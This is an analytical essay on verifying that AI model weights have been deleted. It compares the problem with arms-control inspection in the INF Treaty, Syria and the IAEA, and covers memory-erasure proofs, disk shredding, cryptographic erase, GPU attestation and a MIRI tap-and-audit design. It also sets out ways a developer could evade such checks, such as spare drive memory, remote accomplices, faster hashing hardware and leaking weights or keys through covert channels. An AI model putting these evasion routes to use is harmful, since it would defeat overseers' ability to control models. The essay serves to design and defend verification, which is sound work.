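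Even a government that wants to declare all its chemical weapons may be unable to do so. Mohamad Katoub, Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, told Arms Control Today that he does not expect "a 100-percent accurate declaration", as Flatoff (2026) reports in *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*. He partly blames Israel's airstrikes on known chemical stockpiles after Assad fell, which may have destroyed weapons but also destroyed evidence of how many there had been. In January 2026, inspectors visited sites near Aleppo, and the Syrian army opened an investigation into how 75 undeclared cylinders had disappeared from one of them.

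A verifier that watches a developer wipe every drive on its baseline declaration knows about as much as the OPCW did in Syria once the declared chemicals were gone. It may then notice inconsistencies, such as a training run in the job logs that matches none of the listed models. But in Syria, twelve years of inconsistencies did not lead anyone to the hidden bombs until people with access to the archives chose to cooperate. The OPCW holds that Syria's obligations survived the change of government, and it asked the new authorities to preserve the sites, papers and electronic devices they found. The closest equivalent to a change of government at a company is a takeover, a bankruptcy or a new chief executive. A deletion order could likewise bind a company's successors, so that new owners who find an old checkpoint would have to report it.

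### How much certainty is enough?

Arms-control negotiators do not ask for proof that nobody has hidden anything. The United States insisted from the start that any INF agreement be "effectively verifiable". Paul Nitze, who advised Reagan on arms control, explained to the Senate in 1988 what that meant. If the other side went beyond the treaty's limits in a militarily significant way, the US should be able to detect it in time to respond and deny the other side the benefit. The standard can be written as a comparison of times:

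time to detect + time to respond < time until the violation matters

The IAEA has a similar aim for civilian nuclear programmes. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda, 2026) describes it as the "timely detection" of the diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material. Under either aim, a verifier can accept that it will miss small violations.

Missing small violations is tolerable with missiles because small violations achieve little and large ones are hard to hide. Suppose, with an invented figure, that each hidden missile has a 2 per cent chance of being noticed in a year, independently of the others. The chance that the verifier notices at least one is

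1 missile: 2 per cent

100 missiles: 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87 per cent

A state that hid one missile would probably avoid detection, but it would gain almost nothing over a rival with thousands of nuclear weapons. A hidden force large enough to matter would probably be detected within a year. It would also need crews, spare parts and test flights, all of which take time and attract attention.

A developer that hides one copy of a model's weights has everything it would have with a hundred, so a verifier has to rule out even a single hidden copy. The copy needs no maintenance and works as well after ten years as on the day it was hidden.

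The standard is still useful if the verifier applies it to the use of the model rather than to the copy. How quickly a hidden model could do harm depends on the kind of harm. A company using it to automate AI research would need thousands of chips running for months, and monitoring the chips might well give enough warning. A few people using it to help make a pathogen might get what they need in an afternoon on one machine. Even for the same files, effective verification of deletion may therefore be feasible for the first ability but not the second.

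Syria also shows that detecting a violation does not guarantee a response. Inspectors reported serious gaps in Syria's chemical weapons declaration for years before the attack at Khan Shaykhun. But their findings were too vague to identify which depot to search, and Syria's ally Russia could veto action in the UN Security Council. Panda similarly argues that the main obstacles to strong verification of nuclear weapons have been political rather than technical.

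### The case against planning for the worst

Panda, a nuclear-weapons analyst writing with James McKeon, argues that good verification helps governments avoid worst-case planning. Governments can't ignore the worst scenarios when a technology could have terrible consequences. American planners, for example, never stopped fearing a Soviet first strike. Uncertainty about what a rival can do then pushes governments into costly precautions. Verification is valuable because it reduces that uncertainty, even if some remains.

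The case of Iraq supports this argument, since the US treated every gap in Iraq's weapons accounts as evidence of hidden weapons and went to war over weapons that no longer existed. Applying the same reasoning to AI would make every deletion worthless, because nobody can ever rule out a copy on a hidden drive. A government that insisted on ruling one out would either refuse all agreements or demand searches too intrusive for any other government to accept.

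The worst case, in which a developer secretly keeps a copy, is more plausible for model weights than it was for missiles. Hiding an SS-20 regiment for years would have been an elaborate operation, and a planner who assumed it had happened could fairly be accused of paranoia. Keeping a copy of a model is about the easiest way to cheat. A verifier that follows Panda's advice should therefore assume that a determined developer could have kept a copy, and focus on the practical task of noticing quickly if it is used.

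Panda also complains that people writing about AI switch between two kinds of nuclear verification without distinguishing them. The IAEA monitors civilian programmes inside a country to check that nobody diverts material to weapons, while arms-control inspectors check that states comply with agreements they have made with each other. Verifying deletion involves both. Watching a rival destroy a model resembles inspecting the elimination of missiles under the INF Treaty, while monitoring the rival's chips afterwards resembles IAEA work, because the chips stay in use for legitimate purposes.

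### What would work for weights

The INF Treaty's lists would work well for model weights. A baseline declaration could give the location and hash of every copy, and the law could treat a copy anywhere else as a breach, whatever the reason, so that the verifier would not have to prove intent. The rule about launch canisters is also worth adopting in part. A regulator could presume that any encrypted file large enough to hold the model does hold it, unless the developer opens the file. This is reasonable for a company's own archives but would be unworkable for a cloud provider, whose customers store huge numbers of encrypted files that the provider cannot read.

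Agreeing on a method of destruction would also carry over to AI. Before wiping anything, the two sides could settle how many times to overwrite each kind of drive, which drives to shred and what the inspector has to see. Shih, Song and colleagues, a group of Chinese and Western authors, stress this kind of preparation in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Safe AI Forum, 24 November 2026). They draw on past cooperation to examine how broad goals for AI can become concrete claims that somebody can check. The INF negotiators did this when they turned a ban on a class of weapons into rules about canisters, vehicle lengths and map coordinates.

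Shih and colleagues group the ways of checking such claims into oversight, proof and infrastructure, and treat them as complementary. They are cautious about how far the precedents apply, noting that the mechanisms vary in maturity and that mutually acceptable arrangements need more research and testing. Their caution is justified because the US and China have never had a treaty like the INF with each other, so neither has years of experience inspecting the other's weapons. China does, however, admit OPCW inspectors.

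Watching for new production is the step that carries over best to AI, because retraining a large model takes many chips and a lot of electricity. Andersson Sundén and colleagues recommend continuous monitoring of power grids, chip exports and cloud services as the main layer of an AI treaty, with inspectors visiting when something looks wrong. In their database of 99 treaty compliance mechanisms agreed from 1959 to 2015, inspectors from international institutions used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as inspectors whom states sent to check each other. All ten clauses protecting national surveillance and all seven bans on concealment came from bilateral treaties, so an AI treaty with many members would have no multilateral precedent in the database for including them.

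These figures show what states agreed to, not whether it worked. In *Trust but Quantify*, from the same Uppsala University project, Wan, Miars and colleagues (2026) point out that verification tools are not all equal and try to measure how intensive each agreement's verification is. Syria shows why such a measure would be useful, since the Convention had some of the strongest inspection rights of any treaty, but nobody used the strongest of them.

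Nuclear precedents are also more useful for verifying training than for verifying the storage of weights. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, looks at three types of nuclear agreement and applies the lessons mainly to AI development that relies on thousands of chips. Unlike a hidden file of weights, a hidden training run on that scale has something in common with a secret missile factory.

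### What copying breaks

Counting is the first missile verification method that fails for model weights, because wiping 654 copies does not eliminate a model if there is a 655th. The baseline inspection has the same problem. The verifier could check a list of missiles against factory output and satellite photographs, but it has nothing similar for checking a list of copied files.

Close-out inspections would lose most of their value for deleted AI models. An SS-20 base had special buildings that a satellite could recognise, and removing them made it harder to bring the missiles back. A data centre that has wiped a model looks the same as before and can load the model again from a copy in minutes.

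The factory gate is more interesting, because it has a partial equivalent. An inspector can't measure the length of a file, but can measure how much data leaves a building. Suppose that a service sends out ten million answers a day, each of about six kilobytes:

10⁷ × 6 × 10³ bytes = 6 × 10¹⁰ bytes, or 60 gigabytes a day

If a meter limited outgoing traffic to that amount, a 500-gigabyte copy would take more than eight days to send, even if it replaced all answers to customers. If the copy were spread over a year, it would make up only about 2 per cent of the traffic, so the meter would have to be combined with checks on what the traffic contained. Guards would also have to search people for drives, whereas the inspectors at Votkinsk could ignore anyone on foot.

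Such a gate would have to be in place before training began. The Americans could start watching Votkinsk in 1988 because they had other ways to count the SS-20s that had already left the plant. A meter installed after a model had been in service for a year would not detect copies made during that year.

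## An experiment in proving that an AI server's memory was wiped

Destroying a model's weights is harder to verify than destroying a missile, which inspectors under the INF Treaty could watch burn. Nobody can see whether a server's memory still contains the weights, and the server's owner controls the software that reports what is stored there. A proof of secure erasure addresses this by requiring the server to fill its memory with data the verifier specifies, which leaves no room for the weights, and then to return pieces of that data on demand.

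Computer scientists developed the method to clear malware from cheap devices such as sensors. In 2026 Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, tried it on the kind of server that runs large AI models. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* lists memory wipes among the firm's ongoing projects, along with a pilot verification system on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips.

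### Filling a small device with random data

Daniele Perito and Gene Tsudik proposed the first such protocol in 2010 to make sure a device was free of malware before it installed new software. The verifier sends as much random data as the device has memory, and the device returns a snapshot of its new contents, according to *ASSURED* (2018), a paper on software updates. The data has to be random because the device could compress patterned data and keep malware in the space saved.

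*Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua, 2025) describes how Perito and Tsudik avoided the waste of having the device send all the data back. The device returns only a short keyed hash of the data, and the key is the last few bits to arrive. It cannot start hashing until it has the key, and by then it should have had to store everything else.

The verifier still had to transmit a message as large as the device's memory. In 2011 Dziembowski, Kazana and Wichs replaced the message with a short seed from which the device computes the data, but doubling the memory quadrupled the computing time. Karvelas and Kiayias found a faster method in 2014, but they could prove erasure for only one thirty-second of the memory.

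All these protocols also assumed that the device was cut off from outside help during the test. Otherwise the device could keep its malware, pass the verifier's data to an accomplice, and let the accomplice answer. Enforcing this meant jamming radio signals or putting the device in a metal cage. *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues, 2024) relaxed the assumption by allowing an accomplice with unlimited memory and computing power, as long as it is too far away to answer within the verifier's time limit.

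Gil-Pons and colleagues ran seven protocols over Bluetooth on three microcontrollers with 138 to 440 kilobytes of memory. All seven were feasible, though slow devices needed several seconds, and none was best in every setting. A rack of GB200 servers has 30.2 terabytes of fast memory, according to NVIDIA's *DGX GB200*. That is about 70 million times as much as the microcontroller with the most memory.

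### Computing the data from a seed

Amodo used a protocol from Bursuc and colleagues that works in three steps:

1. The verifier sends a short random seed, which selects a hash function *H* for the session.
2. The device uses *H* to compute a long series of values, called labels, and fills its memory with them.
3. The verifier asks for the label at a random location and times the answer. It repeats this many times.

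Each label is a hash of its own number and of certain earlier labels, its parents:

*L*(*n*) = *H*(*n*, *L*(*p*₁), …, *L*(*p*ₖ))

The labels and the links between them form a graph. A label without parents is *H*(*n*). To compute any other label, the device first has to compute every label that leads to it.

The choice of parents affects how easily a device can cheat. If each label had only one parent, the label just before it, a cheating device could store every hundredth label and use the other 99 per cent of its memory for something else. When the verifier asked for a missing label, the device could recompute it from the last stored label before it, using at most 99 hashes. That would take about 2.4 millionths of a second at the speed Amodo measured on a server processor.

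Bursuc and colleagues therefore designed a graph in which there are no such shortcuts. Suppose the device should store *m* labels but keeps only enough data for nine tenths of them. Whichever labels it keeps, at least a tenth of those that the verifier might request are then at the end of a chain of at least *γ* hashes, all of which the device would have to redo. Adding processors does not shorten the chain, because each hash needs the result of the one before. If *q* is the number of hashes that a cheat can compute before the time limit, the test is secure when

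*q* < *γ*

This requires a lot of extra computing. The device uses most of the labels in the graph only to compute the ones it keeps, and overwrites them as it goes. To store 2ⁿ labels, it has to compute a number of labels that grows roughly as 2ⁿ × *n*².

### The trials on a Raspberry Pi and an H200 server

According to *Memory Wipes*, a post by samdorey in Amodo's newsletter, the engineers began with a Raspberry Pi 5, a computer about the size of a bank card. They built a stripped-down version of Linux, without a display driver, and put the wiping program into its core because the operating system decides where an ordinary program's data goes and may move it to disk. The program overwrote more than 1,900 of the Pi's 2,000 megabytes of memory and all of an attached solid-state drive. When the engineers set the wrong boundary for the memory to be wiped, the program overwrote part of the operating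 system and the machine crashed.

They then measured hashing speeds on a server with a 32-core AMD processor and an Nvidia H200 GPU, the type of chip that does most AI computing. The server's main memory, which belongs to the processor, came to 130 gibibytes in their example. With labels of 32 bytes each, the calculation is

130 GiB ÷ 32 bytes ≈ 4.4 × 10⁹ labels to store

Hashes needed, including scaffolding: 9.1 × 10¹²

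9.1 × 10¹² ÷ (40.9 × 10⁶ per second) ≈ 222,000 seconds, or between 61 and 62 hours

The device computes more than 2,000 hashes for every label it keeps, according to Amodo's corrected figures. The first published figures were wrong because they were calculated without part of the rule that only labels that are hard to rebuild may count.

The engineers cut the time by splitting the memory into chunks, each with its own smaller graph. How small a chunk can be depends on the time limit. They assumed that a question and its answer take one millisecond, in which the processor could compute

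*q* = 40.9 × 10⁶ per second × 0.001 seconds = 40,900 hashes

The graph's design requires *γ* to be a power of two, so the experiment used the next one up, 65,536. Each chunk therefore has 65,536 labels and occupies two megabytes.

Chunking saves time in two ways. First, it reduces the scaffolding per label, which grows with the square of the logarithm of the number of labels. That logarithm, in base two, is about 32 for the whole memory and 16 for a chunk, so each label should need about a quarter as many hashes. Second, the server can work on many chunks at once. Scaling up the H200 measurements, samdorey estimates that a GB200 compute tray, one of the 18 in a rack, would take 2,565 seconds (about 43 minutes) to fill its main memory and GPU memory. Amodo has not wiped a GB200.

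The security margin is rather small. At the measured speed, rebuilding a missing label takes 1.6 milliseconds and the limit is 1 millisecond, so a developer whose hardware hashed 60 per cent faster could cheat undetected. The developer chooses the hardware, and a chip built only for this hash might well be that fast. Doubling *γ* would double the margin and, by the rule above, add only about 13 per cent to the hashing.

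Amodo used a standard hash function, BLAKE3, on the GPU and a faster construction built from the AES cipher for the main memory. Using two functions makes it harder for the GPU to help the processor cheat. But samdorey acknowledges that the AES construction is not a cryptographic hash. Anyone who knows an AES key can run the cipher backwards, and the device has to know the key. Bursuc and colleagues prove their protocol secure for an idealised hash that nobody can reverse, so their proof doesn't automatically cover Amodo's version.

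### Why disks take a day

The 43 minutes leave out the disks. Amodo filled a one-terabyte solid-state drive with an advertised writing speed of 4,000 megabytes a second. It reached that speed for the first 12 gibibytes or so. Drives like this keep a small, fast region for recent data, and once that is full they write much more slowly. The speed dropped to between 70 and 180 mebibytes a second, and the whole drive took about an hour and 35 minutes. For a GB200 system with 15 terabytes of storage, the average speed gives

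15 × 10¹² bytes ÷ 160 MiB per second ≈ 89,000 seconds, or about 25 hours

Writing to several drives at once should be faster, and Amodo plans to test this. If the 15 terabytes were spread evenly over eight drives as slow as this one, the job would take about three hours.

The firm considered sending random data over the network instead, as Perito and Tsudik did, and decided against it. A link carrying 400 gigabits a second would need two to three hours to deliver the 500 terabytes that a whole rack requires. But most of those 500 terabytes are disk. For the rack's fast memory alone, the same link would need

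30.2 × 10¹² bytes × 8 bits ÷ (4 × 10¹¹ bits per second) ≈ 600 seconds, or 10 minutes

That is less than a quarter of the time Amodo expects a tray to need to compute its own labels. The older method would also remove the worry about fast hashing chips, since no amount of computing can recover random data that a device has thrown away. The verifier would need a machine that can generate random data at that rate, which seems a modest requirement. For a server without disks, the older method may be better.

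Amodo wants to wipe servers repeatedly while they are in service, and combine the wipes with network taps (devices that record a server's traffic) to confirm that the servers run only declared work. A data centre could hardly stop for a day each time. But a developer deleting a model has to wipe its servers only once, so the wait matters little.

### How many locations to ask for

The verifier cannot ask for every label, so it takes a random sample. If a share *f* of the memory does not contain what it should, each question has a chance *f* of landing on a missing label. With *n* independent questions, the chance of catching the cheat is

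1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

For 1 per cent of the memory and 500 questions, the verifier's chance of catching the cheat is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.993. Bursuc and colleagues prove essentially the same limit for their protocol, for a cheat that does not guess. In their example, a device hides malware that takes up six of its 100 kilobytes of memory. Its chance of passing 112 questions is 0.94¹¹², or about one in a thousand.

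On an AI server, 1 per cent is a lot of space. In a GB200 rack it comes to 302 gigabytes, more than half of the 500-gigabyte compressed copy of a trillion-parameter model discussed earlier. The verifier should therefore start from the size of what it fears the developer has kept:

| Data kept in a rack with 30.2 terabytes of fast memory | Share of memory | Questions for a 99% chance of detection |
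|---|---|---|
| 500 gigabytes (a four-bit copy of a trillion-parameter model) | 1.7% | 276 |
| 302 gigabytes | 1% | 459 |
| 1 gigabyte | 0.003% | About 139,000 |

Even 139,000 questions take under two and a half minutes at a millisecond each. Working out the right answers takes longer, because the verifier has to rebuild each chunk it asks about. By the rule of thumb for scaffolding, rebuilding a chunk takes about 34 million hashes, or a little under a second at Amodo's measured speed. Five hundred chunks would take seven minutes and 139,000 about 32 hours, unless the verifier used more processors. The verifier can do this work in advance or while the server is filling its memory.

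The formula also assumes that one wrong or late answer fails the test. Real servers sometimes answer late for reasons other than cheating, and memory errors occasionally corrupt a bit. MIRI warns that a technical mismatch does not show what caused it, so a cheat may pass off a violation as a malfunction, while a verifier that treats every fault as a violation will soon wreck the agreement. If the verifier forgives two bad answers in 500, its chance of catching someone who has kept 1 per cent of the memory falls from 99 per cent to about 88 per cent. Asking 1,000 questions with the same allowance raises it above 99 per cent again. The two sides need to agree on the allowance beforehand, or they will argue about it after the first bad answer.

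### Wiping everything at once

If the verifier wiped one disk at a time, the developer could move the weights to a second disk while the first was filling up, and move them back afterwards. The same goes for trays that can exchange data. All the memory that a server can reach therefore has to hold labels at the same time, and the verifier has to choose its questions at random from all of it. Because all of this memory has to be filled before the questions start, one slow drive can keep a whole rack out of service.

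Anything outside the wiped set could still help the server answer, and Amodo's assumption of a one-millisecond delay looks generous. Overestimating the delay is cautious when the danger is that the server rebuilds its labels, because it leads to a larger *γ*. But if the verifier really allowed a millisecond for each answer, other machines could answer on the server's behalf. Light travels about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in that time, so the other machine could be tens of kilometres away. Data-centre networks respond within microseconds, so a server in the next room would have plenty of time.

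The verifier could set a much shorter limit, which would require placing its equipment close to the server, or disconnect every cable that leads out of the wiped set. Either way, somebody has to go into the building. MIRI's design for a wider verification system, which includes memory wiping as one of several extra defences, also depends on guards and on inspectors who check the wiring.

The inspectors also need to know how much memory the server has. The test shows that the server has stored at least a certain amount of the verifier's data, which proves erasure only if the server has no room for anything else. Someone who had installed larger memory modules could fill the declared amount with the verifier's data, answer every question correctly and keep the weights in the rest. Inspectors could catch a crude version of this trick by opening the case and reading the part numbers.

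Timing can help show where data is stored. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) includes a test in which a GPU hashes data faster or slower depending on whether the data is in its own memory or has to come from elsewhere. The test doesn't rely on the chip's own counters, which an owner can forge. The paper presents its measurements as signs of what a GPU is doing and does not claim that they would defeat a determined adversary.

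### What stays unwiped

The wiping program cannot overwrite itself or the parts of the operating system it needs. On the Raspberry Pi, this left up to 5 per cent of the memory unwiped. On the larger servers, samdorey expects to leave less than one gibibyte unwiped, which would have to include GPU drivers and security keys.

One gibibyte is about 0.2 per cent of the compressed trillion-parameter model, so a single server could not hide the model in that space. A large data centre might be able to, because 500 trays with a gibibyte each could hold the whole model in pieces, although the developer would first have to shrink the wiping software to make room. A verifier that wipes many machines should add up the unwiped memory across all of them before deciding that it is too small to matter.

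Solid-state drives are a bigger problem because they contain spare memory that the computer cannot address, which the drive uses to replace worn-out cells and rearrange data. The spare memory is commonly about 7 per cent, or roughly one terabyte for 15 terabytes of storage, which is enough for two compressed copies of the model. A developer who can rewrite the drive's firmware might be able to access it. Since the proof of erasure covers only the addressable memory, the drive could pass while still holding the weights.

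Network switches have memory too, and Amodo has not yet worked out how to wipe it. NVIDIA's manual for its InfiniBand switches describes a command that erases the switch's solid-state drive, partly by deleting the keys that encrypt it. The switch itself then reports that the erasure has finished, so the verifier still has to trust the switch.

Amodo's published trials measure speed and coverage, but nobody in them played a cheating operator, which is typical of the field so far. According to Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*, Amodo's own review ranks adversarial testing among the least developed parts of AI verification. A hostile tester would first try weaknesses like those described above.

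### A wiped server and a deleted model

If the inspectors have checked the hardware, and the drives' spare memory is dealt with separately, a passed test is strong evidence of erasure. That evidence doesn't depend on the honesty of the developer or the chip maker. The verifier also learns nothing about what was in the memory before, which makes the test easier for a developer with secrets to accept.

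For the same reason, the test cannot show that the server ever held the model in question, so the verifier must first match the files' hashes to the baseline declaration.

The result also holds only for the moment of the wipe. A wiped server could reload a 500-gigabyte model over the 400-gigabit link in ten seconds. The wipe doesn't show whether a copy exists elsewhere, such as on a drive stored in a desk.

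### Ordinary disk wiping and shredding

Companies routinely erase drives when they sell or discard equipment. Many follow Special Publication 800-88 from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which defines three levels of erasure. At the lowest, Clear, the owner overwrites everything the computer can address. Purge makes the data unrecoverable even in a laboratory, using the drive's built-in erasure commands or, for magnetic disks, a strong magnet. Destroy also makes the drive unusable. NIST's second revision, from September 2025, keeps these levels and leaves most instructions for particular kinds of drive to an industry standard, IEEE 2883.

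A proof of secure erasure is closest to Clear. Bursuc and colleagues distinguish it from tools that protect data against forensic recovery, because malware is harmless once the device can no longer run it. But a developer could take a drive to a laboratory after the inspectors had left and try to recover the weights. A Purge command should reach the spare memory that the proof misses, but the drive's own program carries out the command and reports the result.

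NIST wrote its guidelines for owners who want their data erased so that whoever gets the drive next can't recover it. UTHSC's *Data and Media Sanitization*, a US university's guidance based on the earlier revision of those guidelines, accepts methods that are not on its list if the university has verified them and found them satisfactory. A verifier who suspects the owner can't put much weight on the owner's own judgment, or on a log recording that a drive was purged. The same procedures provide much stronger evidence if the verifier supplies the software, watches it run and reads back random locations afterwards.

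Shredding avoids most of these difficulties. An inspector can watch the drive go into the shredder, which destroys the spare memory along with the rest. The pieces have to be small, because a single flash chip can hold a terabyte and might pass through a coarse shredder intact. The US National Security Agency requires particles of about two millimetres for solid-state devices.

Cutting the power is an even simpler way to clear the server's main memory. 3mdeb's *Conclusions from RAM data remanence tests* (2025) found that most modules at room temperature lose all useful data in under ten seconds. One needed two minutes, so 3mdeb recommends waiting that long. The tests covered ordinary desktop memory but not the error-correcting memory used in servers or the memory inside GPUs. Chilled chips also keep their contents longer. An inspector could allow for these differences by waiting an hour.

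For a single deletion, the best method is probably to hash the files, shred the disks, and leave the server unplugged while the inspector watches. This way the developer loses some drives but keeps the expensive chips. Proof of secure erasure is more useful when a server must stay in use and the verifier wants to clear it every week, since nobody will shred the disks that often. It would work best in a data centre designed for it, with the disks in a separate room and only fast memory next to the chips.

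## Attestation and tamper-evident logs in data centres

A memory wipe can show that a server no longer holds a model, but not that nobody copied the model beforehand. To establish that, a verifier needs a record of where the weights have been, and the developer has to start keeping it before there is anything to copy. If a developer kept such a record from the first day of training, the record could largely establish whether all copies have been accounted for.

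### One model's records, from the first checkpoint

Suppose a developer trains a model for 90 days and saves a checkpoint every three hours, which makes 720 checkpoints. After each save it computes the file's hash and sends it to the verifier, who learns nothing about the weights. It also links its records into a hash chain, in which each new hash covers the one before it:

*h*(*n*) = *H*(*h*(*n* − 1), record *n*)

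If the developer later changes or removes a record, every hash from that point on will no longer match the verifier's copy. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025), a survey of ways to check unlearning, describes hash chains as protection against such changes. It also warns that a model's owner who has full access to the training log can alter individual steps without retraining the model. The developer has to send the verifier each hash as training proceeds, because a chain delivered at the end could be entirely invented.

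A developer could still enter a false record when the log is made. To test for this, the verifier can pick a random stretch of training, re-run it from the preceding checkpoint using the logged data, and check whether the result matches the next checkpoint. Baker and colleagues include this method in their scheme but note that a developer might be able to fake results it never computed, so the verifier would need further tests.

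Re-running the training can confirm that the 720 listed checkpoints came from the declared run, but not that they were the only ones saved. The training program could have written another checkpoint to a different disk without affecting the rest, so the developer also has to control where the weights can go.

Some developers already have controls of this kind. Anthropic requires two people to authorise access to model weights, and it limits how fast data can leave the computing environments that hold them. Both controls could produce records useful to a verifier, such as who approved each copy and when. But Anthropic introduced them mainly to stop outsiders from stealing the weights. If the company wanted an unrecorded copy, two of its employees could presumably approve one.

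A log of copies also has to include every copy. A large developer may copy its weights thousands of times, and one missing entry can hide a complete model. Encryption reduces this problem. If the training machines encrypt the weights before writing them to any disk, a copy is useless without the key, so the verifier can concentrate on who has had the key.

Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* outlines how a developer could run a model this way. The weights stay encrypted in storage, and a small program called a loader decrypts them on their way to the AI chips. A separate key server gives the loader the key only after the loader's machine proves it is running the approved code. The server could log each release of the key. Anthropic describes the work as early research and says that not all AI chips fully support the necessary protections yet.

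Anthropic is also exploring arrangements in which other parties, which could include a verifier, check the code and run their own key servers. If the developer encrypted the weights under two keys and the verifier held one, the verifier could make the model unreadable by destroying its key, whatever the developer did. But the verifier could also shut the model down at any time or lose its key by accident. A company might accept these risks from its regulator, but a government seems very unlikely to accept them from a rival.

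### Destroying the key

To delete the model, the developer destroys the key. This makes every encrypted copy unreadable at once, including forgotten backups and stolen drives. The wiping and shredding methods described earlier work only on copies that someone has found.

Companies already use this method, called cryptographic erase, on ordinary data. The July 2025 draft of NIST's *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* says that it typically takes a fraction of a second and may be the only option for cloud storage, where customers cannot access the physical drives.

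However, NIST's conditions for this method are that the owner encrypted all the data before storing it and erases every copy of the key. NIST advises against relying on the method if the owner stored sensitive data unencrypted and then turned on encryption without first wiping the device, or if nobody knows whether this happened. If an engineer once saved a model's decrypted weights to fix a fault, destroying the key would not erase that copy.

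A backup key could make the weights recoverable after the original key is destroyed. Developers have a good reason to keep one, because losing the only key would mean losing a model that may have cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train. NIST warns that anyone with a backed-up or escrowed key might later use it to recover the data. The final guidelines from NIST (2025) include advice on when keys managed outside the device may be acceptable.

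Keys are also much easier to hide than weights. A typical key is 256 bits, or 64 characters in hexadecimal, which fit on the back of a business card. Once a key has left the hardware in readable form, a verifier has even less chance of accounting for every copy than it would with a 500-gigabyte file. So the chip has to generate the key internally and never export it in readable form, and the verifier needs evidence of this from the day the key was made. Evidence that the chip later destroyed its key does not rule out an earlier copy.

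The developer can still back up the key safely by having one security chip encrypt it under a second key, called a wrapping key, that never leaves another security chip. To delete the model, the developer would then have to destroy the keys in both chips, and the baseline declaration would have to list both.

AI chips calculate with decrypted weights, so a server running the model when the developer destroys the encryption key still has a readable copy in its memory. The developer should shut down or wipe those servers first. The encrypted files remain, and anyone who kept one could read it if somebody broke the encryption years later. That risk seems remote with a good modern cipher, but shredding the known drives would reduce it.

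### What the chip's signature rests on

The verifier can't see a key inside a chip, so its evidence that the key has gone would be an attestation, a statement about what the chip is running, signed by another key inside it. Gu, Stephen and colleagues (2025), in *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*, worked out how attestation operates on Nvidia's H100 chip. They combined experiments with patents and talks because Nvidia has published few details. The process has four steps:

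1. During manufacturing, Nvidia burns a unique identity key into the chip. The chip uses it to vouch for a second key, which signs the reports.
2. The verifier's software collects a chain of five certificates linking the signing key to Nvidia. It checks the chain against its own copy of Nvidia's root certificate and asks an Nvidia service whether any of the certificates has been revoked.
3. The chip signs a report with 64 measurements, which are hashes of things such as its firmware and security settings.
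4. The software compares the measurements with reference values that Nvidia supplies.

If an Nvidia chip passes every attestation check, it is genuine, its firmware is approved, and its protections are on. These checks don't identify the AI model, so a program in a trusted execution environment on the server's main processor has to hash the weights as it loads them and include the hash in its own signed statement. Verifying that a key was destroyed also requires a signed statement from a program. The signature can show that a particular program ran, but somebody has to have read the program to know that it erases the key and has no command for exporting it.

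To rely on the signature, the verifier also has to trust Nvidia to guard its root key, publish accurate reference values and not build in a hidden weakness. A US regulator would probably accept this, but the Chinese government probably would not, and the US government would have the same doubts about a Huawei chip.

The signing keys have to stay inside the chip, since anyone who extracted one could sign a false report. Researchers with physical access to the hardware have broken protections of this kind. According to Gu and colleagues, Nvidia's threat model covers a dishonest cloud administrator but excludes the most advanced physical attacks as impractical. That may be reasonable for a cloud company's customers, but a developer that wants to fake a deletion may own the building and have months to work on the chips unobserved.

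Attestation gives the best evidence when the developer rents its chips from a cloud company that has no interest in helping it cheat. If the developer owns the chips, someone also has to guard them.

### A design for rivals who trust no common chip

A 2026 working draft by Naci Cankaya of MIRI describes a verification system for two hostile states. Each side uses its own devices and the two compare results, so neither has to trust a processor made by the other. Cankaya argues that the field should largely give up on building AI chips that both sides can trust. He notes that nuclear arms-control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics of that kind and never succeeded with anything beyond extremely simple chips.

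The system would work like this:

1. The developer divides its AI servers into sealed groups, perhaps a few hundred chips each, that can communicate with the outside only through monitored cables.
2. A network tap on each cable copies the traffic and hashes it. The verifier receives only the hashes, and the developer keeps the traffic. The developer also gets a copy of whatever the tap sends out, so it can check that the tap is not leaking secrets.
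3. Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random. The developer has to feed the matching traffic into an isolated audit room inside its own building. If the traffic is missing or gives a different hash, the developer has failed the audit.
4. At least three small computer clusters in the audit room re-run the work that supposedly produced the traffic. The developer trusts one cluster, the verifier another and a third party the last. A short result leaves the room only if all of them agree.
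5. Guards, cameras and sensors monitor who enters the building, which devices they touch, the taps' wiring and any suspicious radio signals.

Both sides have to inspect only simple optical components, such as a splitter made of fused glass fibres. Neither side needs to take apart the other's processors.

Cankaya assumes a very capable opponent: a government working with all its companies, with some of the best hackers in the world. But he also assumes that this opponent wants to keep its cheating secret. Following the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell, he expects cheating to be deterred when

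chance of detection × cost of getting caught > gain from cheating

A government that has to stay hidden fails if the verifier catches it once, whereas an attacker who doesn't mind being noticed can keep trying methods until one works. The verifier can therefore manage with a fairly small number of random checks. Cankaya calculates that 300 checks have a 95.1 per cent chance of finding a violation that affects 1 per cent of the records, however many records there are.

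This would help with the problem of weights leaking out slowly among ordinary answers to customers. A 500-gigabyte copy sent out over a year would make up about 2 per cent of the traffic in the earlier example. If re-running the work exposes any smuggled piece that the verifier happens to select, then 300 checks spread over the year have a chance of

1 − 0.98³⁰⁰ ≈ 99.8 per cent

of catching at least one.

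The calculation requires the re-run to match the original output exactly. AI chips round numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different result. If the verifier tolerated such differences, a developer could hide data in them. Cankaya argues that exact replay is possible if the developer records the type of chip, the software, how the work was divided among chips, and how many requests the chips processed together. Only the last of these, a single number, changes constantly while a model is in service.

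A cheat might also try to get data past the taps, for instance by radio or through the power lines. Cankaya thinks that defenders can realistically push such hidden channels below a few kilobits per second but not to zero. At one kilobit per second, the compressed model would take

4 × 10¹² bits ÷ 10³ bits per second = 4 × 10⁹ seconds, or about 127 years

to escape, but a 256-bit key would take about a quarter of a second. The physical defences would therefore protect the weights well and the key hardly at all. If the developer has encrypted backups in another building, leaking the key is enough to save the model, so the encrypted copies should stay inside the monitored area too.

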